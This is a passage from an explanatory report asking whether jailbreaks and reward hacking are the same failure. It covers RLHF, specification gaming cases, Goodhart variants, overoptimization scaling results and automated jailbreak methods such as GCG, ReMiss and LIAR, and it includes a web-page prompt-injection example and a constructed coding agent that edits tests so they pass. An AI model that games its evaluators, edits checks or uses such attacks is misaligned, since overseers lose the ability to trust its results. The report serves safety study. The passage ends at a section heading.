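# Are jailbreaks the same phenomenon as an AI system exploiting its own objective?

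## Two kinds of AI failure and the dispute over whether they are one

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes an AI model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its developer's measure without doing what the developer wanted, looks like a different failure. People who study AI risk worried about reward hacking long before chatbots, because a system good enough at finding unexpected ways to score well might find some that do real damage. Jailbreaks are much easier to observe, because anyone with an account can look for one. A great many people have done so since late 2022. People have disputed whether we can learn anything about reward hacking from jailbreaks since the day ChatGPT opened to the public.

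Both failures grow out of the way developers build chat models.

### How a chat model learns to please and to refuse

A language model starts as a predictor of text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at guessing what comes next. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or an insult equally readily, and it has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

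OpenAI (2022), the post that launched ChatGPT, describes the next training steps. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. It then sampled several replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. The last step was reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The chat model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

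In this report, the policy is the system that chooses outputs or actions, here the chat model. The evaluator is whatever scores or checks the policy's behaviour in place of the developer's real goal, which it never matches exactly. For ChatGPT, the evaluator was the reward model and, indirectly, the human trainers whose judgements it learned from. In other cases it may be a software test or another language model.

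The same training process produces refusals. Scott Alexander wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022 that testers put problematic questions to the model, and training penalises bad answers and rewards polite refusals. The model generalises somewhat from these examples, so penalising a racist remark also makes a sexist one less likely. To show the limits of this generalisation, Alexander pointed to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Its researchers had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, but that the rate would never reach zero.

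None of this training reliably removes knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to hotwire a car still has whatever it learned about hotwiring. Training changes when the model shares that knowledge, and a jailbreak reverses that change.

### What each failure looks like

A user who is refused hotwiring instructions, then gets them by asking for a poem on the subject, has jailbroken the model. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the second term, wrote a post distinguishing the two. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model. The application combines its developer's trusted instructions with text from somewhere else, and that text contains instructions of its own. Willison, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, says that an attack isn't prompt injection if nothing combines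 trusted and untrusted text. In one case that Willison reported, Johann Rehberger put up a web page with instructions for any AI agent reading it to download and launch a file. The user of such an agent has asked for nothing improper and may well be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

Both are adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone selected because they make a system fail. A photograph with slight alterations chosen to make an image classifier mislabel it is another example. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased slightly. A user who happens to choose a phrasing that fails has encountered an ordinary error, but the same prompt is an adversarial input if a user found it by trying two hundred phrasings and keeping the one that failed.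 Attacker search here means any process, manual or automated, in which someone outside the system tries many inputs to find one that makes it fail.

Reward hacking does not require an outsider. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), whose title is another name for reward hacking, describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is hard, so the arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward. In another case, a person evaluated the agent through a camera. The agent was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping it. The group had gathered around 60 such examples by 2020.

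ChatGPT had both kinds of flaw from the start, and OpenAI listed them a few lines apart. It wrote that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive and partly because of "well-known over-optimization issues". This is a mild form of reward hacking, in which training made answers longer because the evaluator favored length. The same list acknowledged that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". Wordiness showed up in everyday use, but people had to deliberately seek out the worst harmful responses.

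### The classical argument

The case for expecting such failures is older than ChatGPT, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Any specification of what an AI system should do, and any safeguard on what it may do, has gaps: behaviours that the designers would reject and that their rules allow.
2. A strong optimizer, meaning a system or process that selects for high scores, searches widely among the available behaviours.
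3. A search that is wide enough will therefore reach the gaps, and it will settle in one wherever the behaviour there scores better than the intended behaviour.
4. Patching a gap blocks one behaviour and leaves its close neighbours open, so the search moves to the nearest unblocked option.

The Lego arm illustrates the first three steps. Krakovna and colleagues observed that, to close the gap, the designers would also have had to require that the block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one. Such conditions are easy to miss. They added that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. The same flawed specification can therefore be harmless with a weak system and harmful with a strong one. But a wide search can also find good solutions, such as the move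 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol.

The fourth step is named after *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Suppose a system's criterion ranks option X highest. The designers dislike X and add a penalty P that they think covers it. The system may then choose X′, the option most like X that does not trigger P. This is because the penalty leaves the original criterion unchanged, and options that resemble X tend to score well on it too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that X′ may be just as dangerous as X.

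The entry's running example is an AI told to produce human happiness. If its designers forbid it to administer heroin, it will very likely find some other chemical or trick that has nearly the same effect. People do the same when they expect no penalty for following only the letter of a law. If a profitable scheme is outlawed, they often replace it with one that barely complies.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for the argument to apply: something is conducting a search, the space of options is too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbours of what they are blocking, and the system lacks an exact definition of what is valuable. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because if you forbid the centre square, you can check the whole board to be sure that no other square plays the same part. Chess fails the third, because a chess program has an exact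 definition of a win and doesn't need endless patches to tell good play from bad.

Refusal training in a chat model easily meets the second and third conditions, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request and nobody has written down exactly which replies are harmful. The first condition is harder to apply, because the AI does the searching in the Arbital entry, while in a jailbreak a person searches the AI. The numbered version above doesn't specify who searches, since "a strong optimizer" could be the person or the AI, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that omission matters.

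### The release-day exchange

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of the day, users had found several reliable ways around its refusals. Most relied on indirect requests, such as asking the model to write a scene in which a character answered a question it had refused. Screenshots spread quickly, and within days some users found that prompts copied word for word no longer worked, apparently because OpenAI was already blocking them.

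Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the episode as a small instance of the classical arguments he had been making for many years. He guessed that OpenAI had tried hard at precautions but had nobody on staff as inventive at breaking things as the whole internet. He also proposed a mechanism, which he called a hypothesis that nobody could check. A capability such as explaining how a machine works is spread throughout the network, because predicting text uses it in so many places. Training against its misuse probably doesn't remove it, since a narrow patch ("don't use the capability here") is much easier to learn. A request for a poem then happens to bypass the patch. A person trying many routes can get around a patch more easily than the developers can add one, which Yudkowsky explicitly identified as the old nearest-unblocked problem.

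Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped invent the training method in question, thought this misread OpenAI. He argued that the lab very likely knew such failures existed, since its launch post had said so and the attacks were not hard to find. He considered it reasonable to release the model anyway, because the same information could be found with a web search and the likely harm was small. In his view, OpenAI's problem was that it had no working fix, and imagining more attacks would not have produced one. He still said in the same comment that labs were on track to run a large risk of catastrophic misalignment.

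Some evidence bears on what OpenAI knew. Another participant noted that Anthropic, a rival developer, had 324 crowd workers attack a similar model with little success, which suggested that internal testing finds far fewer attacks than public release does. Christiano replied that, according to Anthropic's paper on that test, its own researchers had informally found role-play attacks that were missing from the crowd workers' data. This favours Christiano on the narrow point, since insiders evidently could find this type of attack without much effort. Yudkowsky also reasonably objected that a vague warning that a model will "sometimes" misbehave would fit a far more robust model than the one OpenAI released. He suggested that labs publish hashes of their known attacks in advance, which would commit them to a text without revealing it. They would disclose the text once the public had found the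 same attack, so outsiders would no longer have to guess what the lab had known.

Christiano also expected developers to solve the problem of keeping a model off forbidden topics. The best case, he wrote, was that simple fixes would fail and push researchers towards more complex methods, which would be more likely to also work against an AI that misbehaves deliberately. On this view, the usefulness of jailbreaks depends on how they get fixed, and a simple patch would have taught researchers very little about anything else. A third participant also expected jailbreaks to become manageable, but hoped nobody would conclude that aligning much smarter models would be as easy.

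Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought that a few more training examples would make the refusals fully reliable, and developers now expect some safeguards to fail. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its second update that developers were combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit the damage when any single one fails. These layers make it harder for an outside attacker to succeed, but they would do less against a policy that had learned in training to satisfy the same evaluators that make up the layers.

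### An earlier sorting

Five years before ChatGPT, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished the two kinds of failure in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten, to test learning agents for safety problems. Each world had a reward function R, which the agent could see, and a performance function R\*, which was hidden from the agent and measured what the designers actually wanted. They called a problem one of specification if the two functions differed, and one of robustness if the functions were identical but the agent still had to cope with some hazard.

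Leike and colleagues classed reward gaming, their term for reward hacking, as a specification problem. In their boat race, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while R\* counts its net progress around the track. An agent that moves back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much reward as one that completes laps, but it makes no net progress. They classed handling adversaries as a robustness problem. In their example, the agent chooses between two boxes, and in one version an adversary predicts its choice from past behaviour and puts the prize in the box the agent is less likely to pick. The scoring is correct, and the agent has to learn to be unpredictable. They placed research on adversarial inputs alongside this problem, and they found that two standard learning algorithms of the day did poorly on both specification and robustness problems.

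The 2017 paper did not discuss jailbreaks, but the definitions suggest a test for them, which is to score the reply a jailbreak produced with the reward model that trained the chatbot. If the reply scores badly, R was right about it and the policy failed to follow R, which is a robustness problem. If it scores well, the flaw is in the evaluator, and the case starts to resemble the boat race. Different jailbreaks could fall into different groups. Sorting them by definition can't settle whether the two groups of failure share a cause.

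### Three answers and the questions that decide between them

One answer is that the two failures are a single phenomenon. Scott Alexander came close to this view on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. OpenAI's chatbot said things the company had tried hard to stop it from saying, and he took this as a sign that the leading companies could not control their AIs. But his account also suggests a difference between the failures. He expected OpenAI to make jailbreaks about as rare as breaches in ordinary computer security, where only the most determined attackers succeed. He thought the company's approach would fail if a single mistake by an AI could be disastrous, or if an AI was clever enough to behave well only while being watched. He said ChatGPT could not do the latter, so that danger depends on an ability that the 2022 jailbreaks did not involve.

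The opposite answer is that the two phenomena are only superficially alike, and that a jailbreak is misuse, in which a person wants something and the model provides it. The researcher Quintin Pope has argued a version of this, objecting that the pressure comes from users and not from the model. On this view, a jailbroken model is no more misaligned than a kitchen knife used to stab someone. Unlike a knife, however, the model has been trained to refuse, so a jailbroken model departs from what its developer tried to teach it. Some people read that as a sign of inner misalignment, in which a model has learned a goal or rule that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere.

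The remaining answer is that the two failures share a form but have different causes. Attackers and training processes both search for cases where satisfying a rule does not serve its purpose, so a single description may fit both. But the two searches may differ in what drives them and in what they can alter. If so, only some findings about one failure would hold for the other.

Choosing among these views depends on four questions. The first is whether the same mathematical description covers both searches. The second is where the optimization pressure (how strongly a search selects for high scores, for instance by trying more options) comes from. It can come from an attacker at a keyboard, a training algorithm or a model working out its own plan. The third is what the search can change. An attacker usually changes only the prompt, while training changes the policy, and an agent at work can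 change files, tests and other things in its surroundings. The fourth is transfer, meaning whether one kind of search finds the same weaknesses as the other, and whether a defence against one helps against the other. Experiments can test transfer directly, and it matters most to someone with an attack result, because two searches could share a formula and still find entirely different weaknesses.

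## Writing both failures as search problems

A search tries options, scores them and keeps whichever scores best. To describe one, we need to specify the searcher, what it varies, the score that guides it, the component it exploits and what the developer wanted. Jailbreaks and reward hacking both fit this description, though the details differ.

| | Jailbreak | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | A user, or a program the user runs | The training algorithm, or a policy that plans |
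| What the search varies | The prompt | The policy's behaviour |
| Which score guides it | How fully the reply complies with a harmful request | The evaluator's score |
| Which component it fools | The policy | The evaluator |
| What the developer wanted | A refusal | Behaviour that is actually good |

To write the jailbreak as a formula, call the policy π and let H(y) measure how much harmful help a reply y contains. The attacker cannot change π and can only choose the prompt x:

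maximize over x: the average of H(y), where y is π's reply to x

For reward hacking, let V(y) be the true value of a reply to the developer and U(y) the score that the evaluator gives it. Training chooses the policy:

maximize over π: the average of U(y), where y is π's reply to a training prompt

Training uses U because nobody can compute V. The two formulas have the same shape, but the policy is fixed in the attacker's formula, while the evaluator is fixed in the training formula.

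For interpreting an attack result, the most important row of the table is the one about which component the search fools. A jailbreak is direct evidence of a flaw in the policy, while reward hacking is direct evidence of a flaw in the evaluator. When a user gets hotwiring instructions by asking for a poem, the user's own score is usually accurate, because they wanted instructions and got them. The policy made the mistake, and the reward model, which took no part in the conversation, might have given the poem a very low score. But when the robot arm hovered between the object and the camera, the policy was doing exactly what training had rewarded, and the person watching made the mistake.

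The distinction is slightly less clear for automated attacks. A program that tries thousands of prompts needs a test for success, such as checking replies for stock refusal phrases. The search can find prompts whose replies pass this test but contain nothing harmful, which is reward hacking inside the attacker's own search.

### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator can overrate the highest-scoring options even without an adversary. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person choosing is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The alignment researchers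 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker later applied the result to agents that search over their own plans.

A constructed example, with figures that are calculated rather than measured, extends this to training and to attacks. Suppose each reply has a true value V and the evaluator adds an error ε, so the score is U = V + ε. V and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest U. Since V and ε have the same distribution, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

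We can also treat the policy's willingness to answer as a score, equal to how acceptable the request really is plus an error. The attacker's position is different because they want one particular harmful thing, so every rewording of the request is equally unacceptable and only the error varies. Choosing the rewording that the policy is most willing to answer therefore means selecting on error alone.

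| Options tried | Selecting on total score: average error | Selecting on total score: average true value | Selecting on error alone: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Under these assumptions, optimizing an imperfect score still works. On average, the top-scoring reply among a million is only half as good as its score suggests, but it is better than the top-scoring reply among a thousand. Someone who knew how much V and ε vary could halve the top score to get an estimate of the reply's value that is right on average.

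The attacker selects on error alone and reaches an error of 3.44 after about 2,000 options, whereas selecting on total score takes a million. A successful attack therefore shows that a large error exists, but a search for good replies would have to try many more options before finding one.

### When a few errors are enormous

The example depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than s is 1/s², for any s above 1. The largest error among 10 options would average about 5.7, the largest among 1,000 about 56, and the largest among a million about 1,770.

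Normally distributed true values don't vary enough to outweigh errors of that size. Among thousands of replies, the one with the highest total score is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value is about the same as a random reply's. A developer looking for good replies and an attacker looking for errors would choose practically the same reply. How much we can learn about reward hacking from an attack therefore depends partly on how the errors are distributed.

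Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this for chat models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers usually try to limit reward hacking by penalizing the policy for moving away from the model it started as. They measure this movement with KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree on the probability of every reply, and grows as the new model favours replies that were improbable under the old one. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

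The policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, but with a small probability, c/t, it gives a reply that scores above t. This adds roughly c to the average score, however large t is. Under heavy tails, replies that score above t aren't that rare in the starting model, so the penalty for making them slightly more common shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy's score can therefore rise without limit while its true value stays the same. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit.

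These theorems show that bad high-scoring policies exist, but training won't necessarily find one. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score would also rule out such policies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether too much optimization is merely useless for the true goal or actively harmful.

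Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and, with the larger model, 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

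Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so "Catastrophic Goodhart" used a jailbreaking tool to look for strings that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. The tool was a faster version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that swaps tokens to find suffixes that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored 2.24, while the chat model's ordinary output averaged 0.33. But the chat model would produce that string with a probability of only about e^−1340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average score. Favouring the best of the chat model's ordinary replies would gain far more for the same divergence.

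In this case, an attacker's method found little that training could use. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so a stronger search might find bigger errors.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated four mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can only select on a metric.

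Regressional Goodhart, also known as the optimizer's curse, occurs because selecting on a noisy metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest version to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Both views can be right, because the correction fixes the overestimate of the selected option's value but doesn't make the metric more precise.

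In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, wind instruments may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a relationship between readings and damage that held in moderate weather will fail in a storm. Similarly, a machine-learning model can fit a simple rule to ordinary cases and be badly wrong about extreme ones.

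Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's own action breaks the link. A teacher who changes grades directly raises the metric without teaching anybody anything.

In adversarial Goodhart, the problem comes from another agent with its own goals. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Sometimes the agent already has different goals and acts knowing how the regulator will select. They call this adversarial misalignment.

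Reward hacking can work through several of these mechanisms. ChatGPT's wordiness is plausibly extremal, because training seems to have increased length beyond the point where it correlated with quality. The robot arm example is causal, because the arm changed the camera's picture without changing what the picture was supposed to show. This example also resembles a cobra effect, since the designers supplied the incentive.

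A jailbreak is closest to adversarial misalignment. The attacker already wanted harmful replies, without any reward from the developer for getting them, and chose prompts knowing roughly how the policy screens them. But calling a jailbreak adversarial only identifies who is causing the failure. As Manheim and Garrabrant note, an adversary still has to work through one of the other mechanisms. For jailbreaks that is often the extremal one, because gibberish suffixes and elaborate role-play are unlike the examples in refusal training. A jailbreak and a wordy answer can therefore result from the same mechanism even though different pressures produce them.

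In the case that worries people most about advanced AI, the policy would be in the attacker's position, with goals of its own, and would choose its behaviour knowing how evaluators will select. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the agent's choices can look unrelated to its goal across all possible situations and serve the goal only in those the regulator's metric selects. Neither a wordy chatbot nor a jailbroken one is an example of this.

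### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a search optimizes harder against an imperfect evaluator. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true value. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of replies. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

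They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite, exactly as in the optimizer's curse example. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

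reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve then bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Throughout, the policy appears to be doing well when judged by the proxy score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

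Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before doing harm. More training data also helped, above about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is slight evidence against the classical idea that a more capable system finds more of an evaluator's flaws, but only two sizes were compared, and both policies were far too weak to plan an exploit.

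The normally distributed example doesn't explain the downturn, because true value never fell in it. Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the shortfall captured by α to regressional Goodhart. They think the downturn, captured by β, is mostly due to extremal Goodhart, because optimized replies differ more and more from those the proxy was trained on.

Kwa and colleagues faced a related puzzle. They proved that light-tailed errors cause no such downturn if they are independent of true value, and they found light tails in reward models. They suspect that the errors aren't independent. In one of their examples, the evaluator scores very good and very bad options exactly right but makes large errors, in both directions, about mediocre ones. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, yet the highest scores go to mediocre options whose errors happen to be large and positive. Selecting harder for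 high scores then drives the expected true value back to average.

Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might break down for stronger ones. These GPT-3 results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so overoptimization evidently doesn't depend on having one. The paper used GPT-4's preferences between replies as the gold score.

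One remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest replies, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add about 0.69βd, and going from three to four only about 0.29βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the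 judgements from every round worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

Repeated patching therefore helped considerably against this kind of search, in which the optimizer doesn't account for the patching. This doesn't show that patches would hold against a person who reads about the fix and looks for a way around it.

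### Two papers that unify the problems

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that jailbreaks exist because the reward function used in training ranks some replies wrongly. They call a reward function misspecified at a prompt if it scores a harmful reply above a harmless one that people would prefer. On this view, an attacker is searching for such prompts.

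Outsiders can't usually inspect the rewards that a developer used, so Xie and colleagues infer them from the finished model. If training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model that training started from, r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the formula gives an implicit reward, log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely training made a reply. If training cuts a harmful reply's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its implicit reward is about −4.6. Their measure, ReGap, is the implicit reward of a harmless reply minus that of a harmful one. They treat a value near or below zero as a sign of misspecification.

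They first tested ReGap on models trained to misbehave when a secret phrase appeared. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a phrase, about 40% with phrases meant for other models, and nearly 99% with the right phrase.

They then built an attack, ReMiss, which searches for readable suffixes that lower ReGap and trains a language model to write more of them. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten attempts worked. On the test requests, ReMiss succeeded 94% of the time against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, compared with 81% for GCG. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily, ReMiss succeeded only 11% of the time. ReGap also distinguished successful attacks from failures better than the usual measure, the probability of one chosen harmful reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,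 ReGap scored 0.97 and the usual measure scored 0.82.

These results show that ReGap is useful for guiding attacks, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes jailbreaks. The implicit reward is defined by the policy's own behaviour, so the reward of a harmful reply automatically rises when a suffix makes the policy much more likely to give that reply and doesn't do the same to the reference model. Calling the reward misspecified therefore largely restates that the attack worked.

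The implicit reward would match the reward used in training only if training had found the best possible policy for every prompt, including prompts it never tried. That is doubtful for jailbreak prompts, where the real reward model might give a much higher score to a refusal that the policy never learned to give. The results also contain a small mismatch, because ReGap stayed positive for every attacked prompt on Llama-2-7B-chat even though a few attacks on that model succeeded.

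Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, start from the attacker's side. They treat the attacker as a language model ρ that writes a suffix q for a harmful request x, and give it this objective:

maximize over ρ: the average of R_unsafe(x, q) − β · KL(ρ, ρ₀)

R_unsafe is high when the target model is likely to comply, β now sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ₀ is an ordinary language model whose text the suffixes should resemble. This is the formula for training a chat model from human feedback, with an unsafe reward in place of a safe one.

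Their attack, LIAR, is best-of-n sampling. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes N suffixes for each request, and the attacker keeps the one that works best. They proved that the shortfall from an ideal attacker, ρ\*, is at most KL(ρ\*, ρ₀)/(N − 1). More tries therefore bring the attack closer to the ideal, although the bound is weak when the ideal suffixes are very unlikely text.

Across six target models, LIAR succeeded on 33% of AdvBench test requests with one try, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. GCG reached 86% with one suffix, but that suffix took about 15 minutes to produce, while LIAR produced each of its suffixes in less than a tenth of a second. With a hundred tries, LIAR succeeded on 96% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 but only 37% of requests to GPT-4.1.

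Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a model's training separates safe from unsafe behaviour, which they call Safety-Net. They estimate it from how much different suffixes change the model's likelihood of beginning a reply with "Sure". Models with higher values tended to resist attacks better, but Pythia-7B had a fairly high value and was easy to jailbreak.

Their success rates may be inflated by the optimizer's curse because, as they acknowledge, the same evaluator guides the search and decides whether it succeeded. If an evaluator misclassified 1 in 100 harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, a hundred harmless replies would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Their own tests contain a hint of this. In a hundred tries against Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 96% when the target wrote 32 tokens and 87.5% when it wrote 150, because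 a longer reply has more chances to include a phrase that the evaluator recognises as a refusal.

### From a shared equation to a shared cause

The formula from Beetham and colleagues describes an attack if the reward is unsafe and safety training if the reward is safe. This doesn't show that attacks and safety training have the same cause, because the formula describes almost any search that maximizes a score while staying close to a starting point. Picking the best of ten job applicants from their CVs, for example, is also best-of-n sampling. The fact that jailbreaks and an AI system exploiting its own objective share this form is a good reason to borrow mathematics, such as the bound on best-of-n attacks, but weak evidence of a common defect.

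Two failures share a cause in the useful sense if repairing one defect would reduce both. If the evaluator scored every possible reply correctly, reward hacking would be impossible, but jailbreaks might still work. Training would cover only some of the prompts that people can write, and an attacker might find one where the policy had not learned to refuse. The Lego arm exploited its reward even though it took no prompts and so nobody could have jailbroken it.

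A partial common cause is still plausible. The policy and the reward model are usually both neural networks trained on a limited set of examples, and both can go wrong on inputs unlike those examples, which is the extremal mechanism again. If this mechanism accounts for most jailbreaks and most reward hacking, methods that make networks more reliable on unfamiliar inputs should help with both. These methods would not improve an evaluator that consists of software tests.

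Developers could check this with models they already have. Leike and colleagues' definitions suggest one test, which is to score jailbroken replies with the original reward model. Developers could sharpen it by also scoring a refusal of each request and comparing the two scores. They could also retrain the policy with a larger reward model, keep everything else the same and see whether jailbreaks become rarer. By contrast, a filter that blocks suspicious prompts could cut the jailbreak rate sharply without correcting any error in the reward model. Experiments that run an attacker's search and a training search against the same evaluator test the link more directly. Even if both searches can reach the same flaw, something still has to push the policy towards it when no attacker is present.

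## Identifying who applies the optimization pressure

A flaw does no harm until something leads the system to it. An outside person can do this by searching for inputs that make the system fail. Training can do it by making a failure more common when the evaluator scores it well. A deployed system can also find the failure on its own while working out how to reach a goal. An attack result shows what an outside person can do, so anyone using it as evidence about training or the system's own plans first has to identify what applied the optimization pressure.

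### Telling the three sources apart

A transcript is rarely enough to identify who applied the optimization pressure, because harmful instructions read the same however the model came to write them. Changing one factor at a time and checking whether the failure persists helps more.

| Source of pressure | What to change | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| An outside person | Replace the crafted prompt with plain requests for the same thing | The failure becomes rare or disappears |
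| The training process | Give ordinary prompts to copies of the model saved earlier and later in training | The failure grows more common as training goes on, and the evaluator scores it well |
| The deployed system's pursuit of a goal | Keep the model fixed, and alter the task so that the misbehaviour no longer helps | The misbehaviour stops, or a different one replaces it when someone blocks the first route |

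Suppose a model gives hotwiring instructions to one in 10,000 people who ask plainly, but to nine in ten who add a certain string of gibberish. The string caused the difference, and someone had to find it. No one had to search for a prompt that made ChatGPT wordy. If training caused the wordiness, as OpenAI thought, copies of the model from earlier in training would have given shorter answers.

Separating a habit learned in training from a plan made on the spot is harder, because both appear without an attacker. In a constructed case, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass does so by editing the test. Its developers could tell it that a separate copy of the tests will decide the result, so editing no longer helps. An agent acting from habit would tend to edit the test anyway, while one that was planning would probably stop. The developers could also lock the test file and see whether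 the agent tries something else, such as replacing the program that runs the tests. Neither check is conclusive, because training on varied tasks can produce habits that depend on exactly these details, and a flexible enough habit is hard to distinguish from a plan.

The sources of pressure can also combine. OpenAI trained ChatGPT against jailbreaks that people had used on it, so pressure from users became part of the training process. In some automated attacks, a language model writes the prompts, but the pressure still comes from outside the target because a person set up the search and chose its aim. Some failures, such as miscounting the words in a sentence, are usually simple mistakes that involve no search.

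### Pope's case that training has no adversary

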